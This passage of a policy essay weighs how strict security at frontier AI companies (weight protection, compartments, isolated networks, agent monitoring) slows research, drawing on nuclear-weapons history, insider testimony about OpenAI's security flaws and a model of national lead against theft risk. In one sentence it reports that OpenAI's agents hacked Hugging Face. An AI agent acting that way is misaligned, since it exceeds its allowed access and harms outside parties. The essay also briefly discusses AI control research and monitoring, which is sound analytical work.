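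New algorithms are also only one source of AI progress. *AI 2027* estimates that they have historically contributed about half, and more computing power the rest. If that is right, and the company keeps buying and using chips at the same rate, a 17% loss in algorithmic research slows overall progress by about 8%, and a 44% loss slows it by about 22%.

Some security measures use up computing power, and that loss doesn't shrink when chips are scarce. OpenAI's expanded monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the inference it checks. If that inference used 30% of a company's chips, monitoring would take another 6%. The draft SL5 limits on training across several sites could take away far more computing power. A company short of chips should therefore worry less about slow approvals than about rules that limit where or how it can use its chips.

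### When AI agents do much of the research

AI agents affect the size of the loss because they run on the weights that the company is protecting. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebases. Anthropic thought AI help made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

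This puts a rough upper limit on how much speed a company would lose if it stopped its researchers from using AI models at all because it feared leaks or sabotage. A company in Anthropic's position in August 2026 would have lost less than half its research speed. The limit rises as the models improve. Once AI help makes research ten times as fast, going without it would cut research speed by 90%.

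Few companies would go that far, because they can run their own models inside the isolated network, which their customers in other secure industries mostly can't do. More likely, a company would let most researchers use only an older model that it trusts and limit the newest one to a few people. The loss would then be the difference between the two models, which might be small in an ordinary month and large just after a breakthrough.

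Agents inside the network lose time when they have to wait for people. Suppose a project needs 100 days of human work, 20 of them on the protected weights. If agents did everything ten times as fast, the project would take 10 days. If people still had to approve each step of the protected work, so that this part took the original 20 days, the project would take 8 + 20 = 28 days. That is still more than three times as fast as without agents, but 64% slower than with agents and no approvals. Each approval takes as long as before, but the delay matters more because the rest of the work is faster.

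Agents also work while approvers are asleep. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, discussing OpenAI's figures, describes one engineer supervising about three working days of agent activity for each day the engineer works. Over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. A researcher with an ordinary laptop can step in from home in the evening. If the agents run on an isolated network that people can reach only from a secure room, an agent that gets stuck at seven in the evening may wait until nine the next morning. Staffing the room in shifts would avoid most of this delay, but some researchers would have to work at night.

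As agents take over the research, the company also needs fewer people with access. In *AI 2027*, a government contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models, and some staff lose their jobs or are moved aside. With so much of the work automated, losing them is "only somewhat costly". That is an assumption of the story, but the reasoning seems sound. The same rule would do much more damage to a company whose researchers still came up with most of the ideas.

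The total loss could be small or large. A company may lose little if it lets its agents run thousands of small experiments without approval, as the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows outside the enclaves. If it instead applies rules written for a few hundred people to a few hundred thousand agents, most of them would be left waiting.

### Whether safety research loses more

Some safety researchers expect strict security to slow their own work more than it slows research on making models more capable. They think the most promising safety work consists largely of experimenting on the strongest available model. This includes AI control, which tests whether safeguards would hold even if a model tried to get around them, and scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise models on tasks that people can't easily check. Both need many people to have broad access to the newest model,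 which security has to limit. In contrast, researchers developing a new training method can start with a small model that doesn't need protection.

Researchers can have broad access to a model without direct access to its weights, which weakens the argument. Control experiments mostly consist of giving a model tasks and reading its answers. Researchers sometimes also fine-tune the model to misbehave, which they could do through an approved interface. Capabilities researchers, by contrast, eventually have to train the largest models, which requires constant access to the weights.

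The difference lies more in k than in s. A large training run is mostly one program that repeats the same steps for weeks, so reviewers can check it once. Safety research is more exploratory, and interpretability researchers in particular keep having to write new code. Smaller models are also a worse substitute in safety research. A new way of arranging a network's layers may well work in both small and large models, but a small model that is too weak to deceive anybody can't show whether a large one would.

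Suppose that capabilities and safety researchers both spend half their time on the protected weights, and that the restrictions make this half take 1.5 times as long for capabilities and three times as long for safety. Capabilities research then loses 20% of its speed, and safety research loses 50%. A year's worth of capabilities work now takes 15 months, during which the safety researchers complete what used to take them seven and a half months. The company therefore reaches the same level of capability three months later, but with almost 40% less safety research done.

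If the numbers were reversed, security would leave the company with more safety research at each level of capability. This is plausible because managers decide who gets access first. When OpenAI moved its research to more isolated systems in the summer of 2026, it gave priority to safety and alignment research. This shows that the harm to safety research isn't inherent in the technology, although it was one company's decision during an emergency and may not hold under commercial pressure.

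*AI 2027* imagines a less favourable choice. Its fictional company restricts knowledge of its newest model to 200 of its own researchers and managers, along with some government officials. Of the 200, 140 work on capabilities, 10 on alignment, and 25 on security, monitoring and control. When security clearances are introduced, officials also push out people who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might talk to the press. The scenario is a warning about this outcome, so its numbers are not evidence. But it shows how safety research could lose heavily even with excellent interfaces, if safety researchers are not given access.

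Safety researchers outside the companies are in the worst position. They can't join a compartment or use an internal interface unless a company invites them, and an isolated network rules out remote access. They would have to keep doing much of their work on public models.

Restricting access to frontier model weights seems to slow interpretability research and work by outsiders, but it is doubtful that it slows research that only needs a model's answers. Nobody has compared the two kinds of research under the same restrictions.

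### Evidence from nuclear weapons research

Nuclear weapons research has the longest record of scientists working under strict secrecy. The physicist Leo Szilard was the most prominent early advocate of this secrecy. *Situational Awareness* recounts that he urged colleagues in 1939 and 1940 to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and that most refused because secrecy went against the habits of open science.

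Szilard later became one of the sharpest critics of secrecy inside the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs. After the war he claimed that restricting what its teams could tell each other had delayed the bomb by more than a year. The two positions are consistent, because the project could have kept results from Germany while sharing them among its own laboratories. But his figure depends on guessing what teams would have discovered had they talked more, and he had spent years in conflict with the project's leadership.

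Edward Condon, the associate director of the Los Alamos laboratory, resigned in April 1943 after about six weeks. In his resignation letter, he complained that the security policy kept Los Alamos from getting information it needed from the Manhattan Project's other sites. His resignation is good evidence that such restrictions can drive away a senior scientist. It is much weaker evidence about their effect on the schedule, since the laboratory still finished its work in little more than two years.

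General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, argued in *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that restricting what each person knew sped up the work. He thought people who knew only what their jobs required would concentrate on those jobs instead of satisfying their curiosity. This makes most sense when the goal is fixed and managers can divide the work in advance, as in building a uranium plant. AI researchers often don't know which problem they are solving until they have solved it, so they gain more from chance conversations.

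Even Groves made an exception to compartments at Los Alamos, where scientists could discuss most of the work with each other and the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held a regular colloquium for them. The bomb's designers made rapid progress under this arrangement, but it also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who passed the design to the Soviet Union. Los Alamos is evidence for both sides of the argument about compartments, and we can't tell from it how much slower the work would have been if Fuchs had been shut out.

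The physicist Richard Feynman's lecture *Los Alamos from Below* (1975) describes a group that worked nine times as fast after learning what its work was for. Feynman supervised the group, young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines. They took nine months to do three problems before he got permission to tell them about the bomb, and then did nine problems in three months. Feynman credited their new enthusiasm, but they also invented better ways of organising the calculations, and practice must have helped. AI researchers already know what they are building, so a company could hardly lose anything like a factor of nine for this reason. A milder version of the effect might slow engineers who write tools for a compartment they aren't allowed to enter.

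On 16 July 2004, the director of Los Alamos stopped almost all work at the laboratory after a laser injured a student's eye and an inventory suggested that two classified disks were missing. Managers restarted the work in stages, and the riskiest activities stayed shut down into early 2005. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed. According to the US Government Accountability Office's review, *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), the laboratory estimated the cost at about $120 million, while the federal agency that oversees it estimated as much as $370 million.

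That is between 5% and 17% of the laboratory's annual budget of a little over $2 billion. Officials with full access to the accounts still disagreed by a factor of three, because the laboratory had no good way to separate lost work from work that people did differently or later. An AI company would have the same difficulty. The stand-down covered safety as well as security, and it was a shutdown, so it is more like OpenAI's pauses in 2026 than like daily work under SL4.

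In 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data went missing at Los Alamos and turned up behind a photocopier. Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, both former members of Congress, investigated for the government and reported in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000) that morale and productivity at the laboratory had been devastated. They blamed a combination of events, including a spying investigation and a wildfire that had forced the town to evacuate, so the damage from security alone is impossible to isolate. The case still suggests that scientists may react worse to suspicion and investigations than to rules they have worked under for years. It also gives reason to doubt that the studies of call-centre monitoring, which found an average effect near zero, would predict what happens after an AI company finds a leak.

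### Evidence from secure data centres

Researchers who study confidential health or census records face restrictions closer to an outbound data limit. They analyse the records inside a secure system, and staff check every table or chart for anything that could identify a person before releasing it. These checks commonly take days and sometimes weeks.

Checking results before they leave the system usually delays a project only at the end, because researchers can see their own results inside the system and keep working. Suppose a project takes 100 working days and sends out results four times, with a five-day check each time. If the researchers had to stop for every check, the project would take 120 days and lose 17% of its speed. If they worked through the first three checks and waited only for the last, it would take 105 days and lose about 5%.

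The comparison with health research has limits. A table of averages is easy to inspect, but a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a large file of activations contains pieces of the weights. Health researchers also tend to plan their analyses in advance and rarely need results within the hour. But an AI company can still copy the useful part of the arrangement by letting researchers see and use their results inside the protected network while somebody checks what they want to take out.

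## The charge that companies chose speed over security

Security measures slow research, which gives companies a reason to resist them but doesn't show that they have. The best-known accusation that they have comes from Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI for about a year before publishing his essays in June 2024.

### What Aschenbrenner claimed

In "Lock Down the Labs", the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner claims that most leading American AI companies reject even basic security measures "if they have any cost or require any prioritization of security". The basic measures he means are the practices of secretive hedge funds or the protection Google gives its customers' data, rather than isolated data centres. He also claims that whenever companies face a hard choice about security, "startup attitudes and commercial interests prevail over the national interest".

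These claims are easy to refute if taken literally, because a single costly measure that a company adopted against its commercial interest would disprove the second. The weaker claim that companies usually put speed first could be true despite many exceptions.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner was more worried about algorithmic secrets than about weights. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China, and that weights would become critical only once models could do AI research themselves. He still wanted companies to start preparing immediately, because securing weights takes years. But he thought algorithmic secrets already needed protection, since companies were developing the methods he expected to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. He thought those methods could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more computing power.

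He described thousands of people with access to the most important secrets, almost no background checks or compartmentalization, and researchers who gossiped at parties. Much of his complaint is therefore about missing vetting and compartmentalization. Brundage expects compartmentalization to hurt research more than restricting access to the weights would, so companies had more to lose from these measures than from most other security measures.

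Aschenbrenner offers little evidence of particular decisions, and he doesn't name a measure that a company rejected or say who rejected it and when. His evidence mostly shows that security was weak. He points out that Google DeepMind's security was at level 0 in its own framework, the lowest of five levels. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who thought China was downloading all American AI research every night but called this an assumption.

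Aschenbrenner's most detailed example is Ding, a Google engineer who pasted the company's AI code into the Notes app on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Currier (2026) quotes a February 2026 Axios story reporting that Ding was found guilty of economic espionage. The case shows that a simple trick could defeat security at the company Aschenbrenner considered probably the best protected, but it doesn't show that Google had rejected a control that would have stopped Ding.

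### The memo and the dismissal

Aschenbrenner described leaving OpenAI in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing weights or key secrets. He showed it to some colleagues and a couple of leaders, and most of them called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

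He says the board then pressed OpenAI's leaders about security, which made the leaders very unhappy with him. Human resources gave him a formal warning, and he says someone there told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024 and told employees that he had leaked information. According to Aschenbrenner, the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. When he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He says OpenAI told him that the earlier warning over the memo was the reason it dismissed him instead of warning him again. The company also complained that he had not been forthcoming during its investigation and had discussed policy with outsiders. He concedes that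 he wasn't always diplomatic about security.

OpenAI denies that he lost his job because of the memo. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the *New York Times* that the company appreciated his concerns and that raising them "did not lead to his separation". The article, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), also reports that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. The hacker copied details of its technology from employees' discussions, but didn't reach the systems where it builds its models. Executives told employees about the breach in April 2023. They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because no customer information had gone missing and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

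The two sides' dates conflict. In a longer version of her reply, quoted by CryptoSlate, Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with this breach and told its board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. But Aschenbrenner says the incident that alarmed him happened while he worked there, a few weeks after he wrote his memo. They may be describing different incidents, or one of them may be wrong.

Neither side is neutral. OpenAI was defending its reputation, and Fortune (2025) reports that Aschenbrenner has since turned his essays into a hedge fund's investment thesis. In his favour, he says he gave up nearly a million dollars in OpenAI shares because he didn't want to sign the agreement that came with them.

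If his whole account is true, OpenAI punished an employee for taking a complaint to the board, which could discourage others from reporting weak security. But it doesn't show that OpenAI rejected a security measure because it would slow research, and his account of the dismissal doesn't mention any such measure.

### What other insiders say

The strongest support for Aschenbrenner comes from William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years on its technical staff. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had not prioritized internal security. He said that for long periods, flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. This is first-hand evidence that a basic protection failed, although he didn't explain the flaws or say exactly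 how long they lasted.

At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether companies reward employees for safety or for getting to market first. Saunders answered that one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity", according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press. He said the company was reluctant to make researchers use a more secure system if that would slow them down or give them extra work.

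Saunders has come closer to confirming the charge than any other named insider. He described OpenAI's motive as well as its weak security, and he had worked there long enough to see how it treated researchers' time. But "reluctant" is weaker than Aschenbrenner's "refused", and Saunders gave no example. He also left OpenAI before the hearing, so his testimony doesn't cover how it made such decisions after he left.

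Saunders's former manager, Jan Leike, led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generation of models, and he listed security first among the areas that needed work. Blumenthal read the statement at the hearing. It shows that a senior manager thought security got too little attention, but Leike didn't explain why in that statement.

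Anonymous insiders make more serious allegations. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists for Gladstone AI, which studies the national security risks of AI. One former OpenAI researcher described two flaws. The first gave users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. The second, which the company's own testers had found and recorded, would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. The researcher said that managers and the security team knew about the flaws but did not address them for months.

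These flaws resemble the ones in Saunders's testimony, so the two accounts may not be independent. The researcher's account is more damaging in one respect, because the researcher says managers knew about the flaws. But Harris and Harris don't report why nobody fixed them, or whether fixing them would have inconvenienced researchers.

They do report a motive elsewhere. Former insiders told them that poor controls at many companies began with "a cultural bias towards speed over security". This is close to Aschenbrenner's claim, but it is the authors' summary of what unnamed people said about unnamed companies. Another former OpenAI researcher suggested that the company's leaders knew China had probably got in and didn't care, because they expected at most a light penalty from the government but thought they would lose their power if they fell behind in the race. The researcher said this was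 a guess, not direct knowledge of what the leaders thought.

In an earlier investigation, from 2022 to early 2024, Gladstone's team heard that executives at some top companies had shut down their own researchers' calls for better security. That would be the kind of decision Aschenbrenner had in mind, but Harris and Harris don't say what the researchers had asked for. They also repeat insiders' claims that states regularly stole leading models' weights. No public evidence has confirmed this extraordinary allegation.

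Jeffrey Ladish, who helped build Anthropic's security team, told Daniel Filan in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* that AI companies were not on track to secure their weights because the necessary controls "make getting work done very difficult". He doubted that star researchers, who can choose almost any job, would move to the desert to work in a secure facility. Ladish was explaining the industry's incentives and didn't describe a decision at Anthropic.

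Nick Joseph, speaking as an Anthropic employee, said in 80,000 Hours's collection of interviews that he didn't expect the company to push for zero risk of theft, because it would always balance security against productivity to some extent. This confirms that Anthropic considers lost research time when it chooses security measures, but any company that wants to keep operating has to do that, so it is weak evidence of neglect.

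| Account | Type of evidence | Does it show that a company rejected a measure to protect research speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner on his memo and dismissal | First-hand, disputed by OpenAI | No; it concerns how OpenAI treated a complaint |
| Saunders's written testimony | First-hand | No; it describes flaws but not why they lasted |
| Saunders's answer at the hearing | First-hand | Partly; he gives speed as the motive but names no measure |
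| Leike's statement on leaving | First-hand | No; it says security needed more effort |
| Former OpenAI researcher on two unfixed flaws | Anonymous, reported by Harris and Harris | No; the reason for the delay is unknown |
| Former insiders on company culture | Anonymous and summarised | Partly; speed is the motive, but no company or measure is named |
| Former OpenAI researcher on leaders' motives | Anonymous guess | No |
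| Ladish on AI companies' incentives | Former insider's analysis | No; it explains why a company might |
| Joseph on risk and productivity | First-hand, about future policy | No; it shows that productivity counts |

None of these accounts identifies a particular measure that a company rejected because it would slow research. But together they make it likely that concern for researchers' time delayed better security at OpenAI until about early 2024. There is much less evidence about motives at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so Aschenbrenner's claim about "most" leading companies goes well beyond what the public record supports.

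### How the companies have replied

OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that the company had started investing in security years before it released ChatGPT. OpenAI had also published a description of its research infrastructure in June 2024, the month Aschenbrenner's essays came out. In it, the company said that access to stored weights needed approval from more than one person, and that its research network could send data only to approved internet addresses.

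Both of these controls can delay researchers, so if they worked as described, OpenAI had accepted at least some basic measures that could slow its work. But the company didn't say when it had introduced each one or how many exceptions it allowed, so Saunders could be right about earlier years even if OpenAI was right about June 2024. Harris and Harris also heard from several researchers that security at frontier companies had improved somewhat in the year before their 2025 report, though they still considered it completely inadequate against states.

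The companies have since accepted measures that slowed their work. OpenAI's tents made collaboration harder, and the company delayed frontier research in the summer of 2026 to secure its systems. According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. Anthropic stopped work on most new product features during its 2026 security effort. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the claim that commercial interests always prevail.

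They also came late. OpenAI acted after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and as it found signs that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. By its own account, OpenAI had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest and had left out some training runs in which models used tools. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Fortune that keeping close watch on agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI didn't say why it had monitored so little before, but one possible reason is the computing power that monitoring requires.

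The two companies also described the summer differently. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, although it had paused some of its own riskier training for several weeks.

These cases are consistent with a company that pays for security once a danger is obvious. That is less damning than Aschenbrenner's account, but it would still worry him. He argued that protecting weights against states takes years of preparation, so a company that waits for an obvious danger could be too late.

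### Other explanations for weak security

A company might have weak security because it can't find enough people to improve it. In the 80,000 Hours collection, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, said that demand for security specialists was "crazily out ahead of the supply". A small team with a long list of problems could easily leave a serious flaw open for months without anyone choosing research speed over security.

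The type of flaw would help tell these explanations apart. An overworked team would leave flaws open even when fixing them wouldn't slow researchers down. A company protecting its researchers' time would fix those flaws and leave only the ones whose repair would slow research. The public accounts of OpenAI's flaws don't include enough detail to make this distinction.

A staff shortage can itself reflect a company's priorities. When Anthropic decided in 2026 that security was urgent, it reassigned product engineers to work on it. Not every engineer can do specialist security work, and Ladish warned that money alone can't buy the highest level of protection. But many basic tasks, such as removing permissions that people no longer need, don't require a specialist.

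Technical difficulty explains why no company has reached SL5. In the same collection, the security specialist Nova DasSarma described an attack on iPhones that didn't require the victim to click on anything. The attackers sent a message containing a hidden file that made the phone's image software build a working computer inside itself, which they used to take over the phone. DasSarma said the only defences were to keep anything important off phones or not have phones, which is hard to enforce in a large organisation.

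The difficulty of security does not explain the flaws at OpenAI well. Limiting which engineers can open a file is an old problem, and Saunders said that hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have got around the controls. His testimony concerns the kind of insider that SL3 should stop, not a state attack like the one on iPhones.

The companies' youth may matter more. Ladish said that most start-ups rationally neglect security because they are more likely to fail from a lack of customers than from a hack. He thought OpenAI could have its weights stolen and still be very successful, since it would keep its engineers and train another model. Filan added that if North Korea stole GPT-4, OpenAI would probably lose no revenue, because nobody there was going to pay for it. Such a theft would mostly harm people outside the company.

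This explanation makes the companies' choice understandable, but they would still be putting growth ahead of security. It also fits Google poorly, since Google had decades of experience protecting data and Ding still got the code out.

Company leaders may also have doubted that theft would do much harm. In 2024, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the *New York Times* that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else had the company's latest technology. Even Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-4's weights were not very valuable to China. If both were right, a company could reasonably have spent little on protecting those weights.

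That argument is weaker for algorithmic secrets, which can improve later models too. It is also hard to reconcile with companies' claims that they would build AGI within a few years. Aschenbrenner says that when he raised this, people at the companies smirked and agreed that they would all end up in a bunker.

Some of the doubt may come from a lack of information. Harris and Harris point out that AI companies didn't receive regular government briefings about the threats they faced. They think even researchers who take security seriously can badly underestimate how hard China will try to steal their work. A company that refuses a security measure for this reason has misjudged the danger rather than knowingly sacrificed the national interest.

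Employees' career incentives can also push a company towards speed without anyone at the top choosing it. David Evan Harris, a former Facebook employee who testified alongside Saunders, recalled an acquaintance who avoided teams that protect users because success there meant that nothing happened. Security engineers have the same problem, since they can't easily show a manager a theft they prevented, while a researcher can show a better model.

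Finally, the companies couldn't take some measures. US and California law prevents OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their nationality, according to The Star. Knight also said the company needed "the best and brightest minds", and that this came with some risks it had to work out.

Saunders's testimony is hard to explain without some preference for speed, because he named it as a reason. The other explanations probably account for much of the rest, and they often lead to the same decision. A manager who doubts the threat and has too few security engineers will readily agree when researchers complain that a new control is slowing them down.

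### The forecast of leaks to China

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American companies would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. He expected some of these breakthroughs to come from reinforcement learning, which makes OpenAI's o1 a good test. OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, in January 2025.

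DeepSeek caught up in only four months, but that doesn't prove that anyone leaked the method. OpenAI had developed o1 in a tent, so a spy would have had to get around the compartments. DeepSeek could also have worked out the method independently or learned from o1's answers. OpenAI and Microsoft alleged soon after R1's release that DeepSeek had taken parts of ChatGPT, according to FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank. OpenAI repeated the allegation to a congressional committee in February 2026.

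The same month, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. The Express Tribune's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026) puts the number of exchanges with the models at 16 million. In September 2026, after the forecast's deadline, three US government agencies warned about the practice. They said six companies based in China had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

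Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities, but outsiders can't easily measure how much, as Just Security notes. It needs only a customer's access, so it differs from the leak Aschenbrenner predicted, in which spies would exploit poor security inside the companies.

In March 2026, within the forecast period, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The code revealed proprietary technology and internal plans. But it was the source code of a tool, not a model's weights or training recipe, so it was probably not a key AGI breakthrough. Ding's theft doesn't count either, because it happened in 2022 and 2023, outside the forecast period.

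Chinese companies also make their own discoveries. Harris and Harris credit DeepSeek with three new techniques that together made its training more than ten times as efficient, and DeepSeek published them. Aschenbrenner had expected American companies to be far ahead unless their secrets leaked, so he would probably see a close Chinese competitor as a sign of theft. Toner (2026) argued in Senate testimony that Chinese researchers are innovative and that several causes, some legitimate and some not, matter at least as much as distillation.

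None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a key training method, so the forecast remains unproven, though it could still be true. Secrets can leak in conversation, and a company that discovers a theft may not announce it, just as OpenAI did not announce the 2023 breach. The lack of a public case is therefore only modest evidence that the companies kept their secrets.

Aschenbrenner also wrote that companies were not on track to protect their weights from countries like North Korea by the time they built AGI. Such protection would require the equivalent of SL4, by his reading of Google DeepMind's scale. In the assessments reported in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still at or below SL3.

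## Whether companies should accept the slowdown

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gives two reasons why companies should accept slower research. The first is that a 10% slowdown might hurt a company that accepts it alone, but the country gains if every company does, because 90% of American progress kept secret is worth more than all of it stolen by spies. The second is that the government will eventually demand strict security anyway, and tightening it step by step will slow research less than doing it all at once.

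He values the lead mainly because it could give American companies time for safety research. With a lead of one or two years, they could spend an extra six months on it at the most dangerous stage. If the lead is only one or two months, he expects a race with no time for caution.

### What a 10% slowdown costs a country and a company

Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead of China, meaning that China would need 12 months to reach what they can do today. If security slows American progress by 10% for 24 months, the companies make 21.6 months' worth of progress in that time and the lead shrinks by 2.4 months. Suppose also that a successful theft would wipe out the whole 12 months. The slowdown then pays for itself if it cuts the chance of such a theft by more than 2.4 / 12, or 20 percentage points, such as from 50% to below 30%. In general,

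Reduction needed in the chance of theft = slowdown × duration / lead

| National lead | 10% slowdown for 24 months | 25% slowdown for 24 months | 50% slowdown for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 60 points | Never pays | Never pays |
| 12 months | 20 points | 50 points | Never pays |
| 24 months | 10 points | 25 points | 50 points |

A 50% slowdown would use up a 12-month lead in 24 months, so even perfect security would leave nothing to protect.

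The calculation assumes that China's speed stays the same, that a theft takes everything or nothing, and that the slowdown loses 2.4 months whether or not a theft happens. The last assumption makes extra security look worse than it is if the theft comes late, because a late thief can take only the remaining 9.6 months. If the chance of a late theft is 50% without the extra security, reducing it by 12.5 percentage points is enough. The calculation also applies the 10% slowdown to all progress, including progress from buying more chips. If only half of progress comes from better algorithms, a 10% loss of research speed means a loss of about 1.2 months, and the reduction needed falls to about 10 points.

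The assumption that every month of the lead is equally valuable also matters. If the country needs six months for safety work and has little use for more, it loses almost nothing when the lead shrinks from 12 months to 9.6, and almost any reduction in the chance of theft justifies the slowdown. If it needs ten months, the same slowdown leaves too little time to finish the safety work, which was its whole reason for wanting the lead.

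The weakest number is the length of the lead. DeepSeek released its reasoning model four months after OpenAI announced o1. With a lead that short, restrictions that slow research by 10% would have to cut the chance of theft by 60 percentage points to be worthwhile. Aschenbrenner could reply that the lead is short because secrets leak, and that it would grow if companies stopped the leaks. He may be right, but nobody has shown that leaks explain the short lead.

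Security measures that slow research by only 10% also seem unlikely to provide enough protection. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought that, even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably steal the weights of a model with human-level abilities if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. The measures needed to stop such an attack are therefore likely to slow research by more than 10%, while those that slow it by 10% may mostly stop weaker attackers. Stopping criminals and less capable states is still valuable, but it does less to preserve a lead over China.

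A single company is in a worse position. If it is three months ahead of a rival that doesn't slow down, a 10% slowdown would erase its lead in 30 months, and a 50% slowdown would erase it in six. This again assumes that the rival keeps a constant speed and that the slowdown affects all of the company's progress. If both companies slow down equally, neither loses ground to the other.

The careful company would also get little protection in return, because a thief could steal from its rival instead. Suppose the careful company is 12 months ahead of China and its careless rival is nine months ahead. By stealing from the rival, China would come within three months of the careful company. The careful company's security can therefore save at most three months of the national lead, and it would lose 2.4 of those months by working at 90% speed for 24 months. This strengthens Aschenbrenner's first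 argument as a case for common rules but weakens it as a criticism of any one company that declines to go first.

### Sharing the cost of security

Brundage accepts that a company can't absorb a slowdown as large as his hypothetical 50% alone, and can't risk annoying its researchers so much that they leave for a competitor. He thinks companies respond by gradually tightening security as much as they think they can manage, and that this won't be enough to stop the most capable states.

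But the size of the slowdown can change. Single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many systems, made companies more secure and saved their staff time. Brundage thinks that good AI security will always impose some burden, but that nobody can know how small it could become until companies run more pilots and publish what they learn.

Private companies have too little reason to pay for this research because much of the benefit goes to others, which is the usual argument for public funding. Brundage compares it to nuclear security, where countries with better controls have helped others secure their stockpiles because almost no one benefits when a bomb is stolen. A company also loses less by sharing a security tool than by sharing a training method, since a rival that uses the tool doesn't get a better model.

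Brundage wants public money to go first to confidential computing, the chip technology that keeps weights encrypted outside a protected zone. He writes that, by all accounts, the versions available in 2025 couldn't handle production-size models and hadn't been tested enough to trust against serious attackers. He suggests research grants, tax credits for chip companies, and a promise that future government contracts will take the technology into account.

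His other priority is open-source interfaces for staff. These could come with worked examples showing, for instance, how to secure the weights of Meta's openly released Llama models on ordinary AI chips. Companies would still have to adapt the designs because their hardware and software differ, but none would have to start from nothing.

Suppose shared tools reduced the slowdown from 10% to 4%. The company three months ahead would keep its lead for 75 months instead of 30, and the country 12 months ahead would need to cut the chance of theft by only 8 points instead of 20. A company might then adopt the tools without waiting for its rivals. But shared research can't reduce the slowdown from every measure. Better software speeds up approvals, but a researcher in a secure room still has no phone, and a colleague in another compartment still can't see the work.

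### Tightening gradually or all at once

Aschenbrenner expects the government to demand a crackdown when companies are close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks a month's delay would matter most at that point. A company with no controls in place would have to introduce them all at once, with no time to find out which ones work.

How much research time gradual tightening saves depends on the size and length of each slowdown. Suppose one company accepts a 5% slowdown for 36 months and loses 1.8 months of progress. Another does nothing for 30 months, then works at half speed for six months during a crackdown and loses three months of progress. Gradual tightening loses less time if the crackdown is certain. If the chance of a crackdown is below 60%, waiting has the lower expected loss, but it leaves the second company's models unprotected for two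 and a half years. The comparison also assumes, optimistically, that the first company has nothing left to change when the crackdown comes.

Introducing controls early will probably go more smoothly. A company that adds one control at a time can fix any problems with it before adding the next, as Google's engineers advised for signed code. It can also avoid the kind of hurried rebuilding that delayed OpenAI's research in the summer of 2026.

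Waiting to restrict access also has advantages. Early controls protect models that will soon be out of date. Confidential computing may improve, and a company whose research is mostly automated can limit access to fewer people. But some of these improvements depend on somebody building the tools and using them on real research first, so they may never happen if every company waits.

The government acted suddenly, as predicted, when the Commerce Department issued its order to Anthropic in June 2026, but the reported trigger wasn't a theft. The order cited national security concerns that CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls undefined. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the United States had never before applied export controls directly to model weights. Because the order was reportedly not a response to theft,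 years of gradual work on protecting weights would probably not have prevented it.

### How Anthropic changed its promises

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a company weighing security against the risk of falling behind. Since 2023 it has published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

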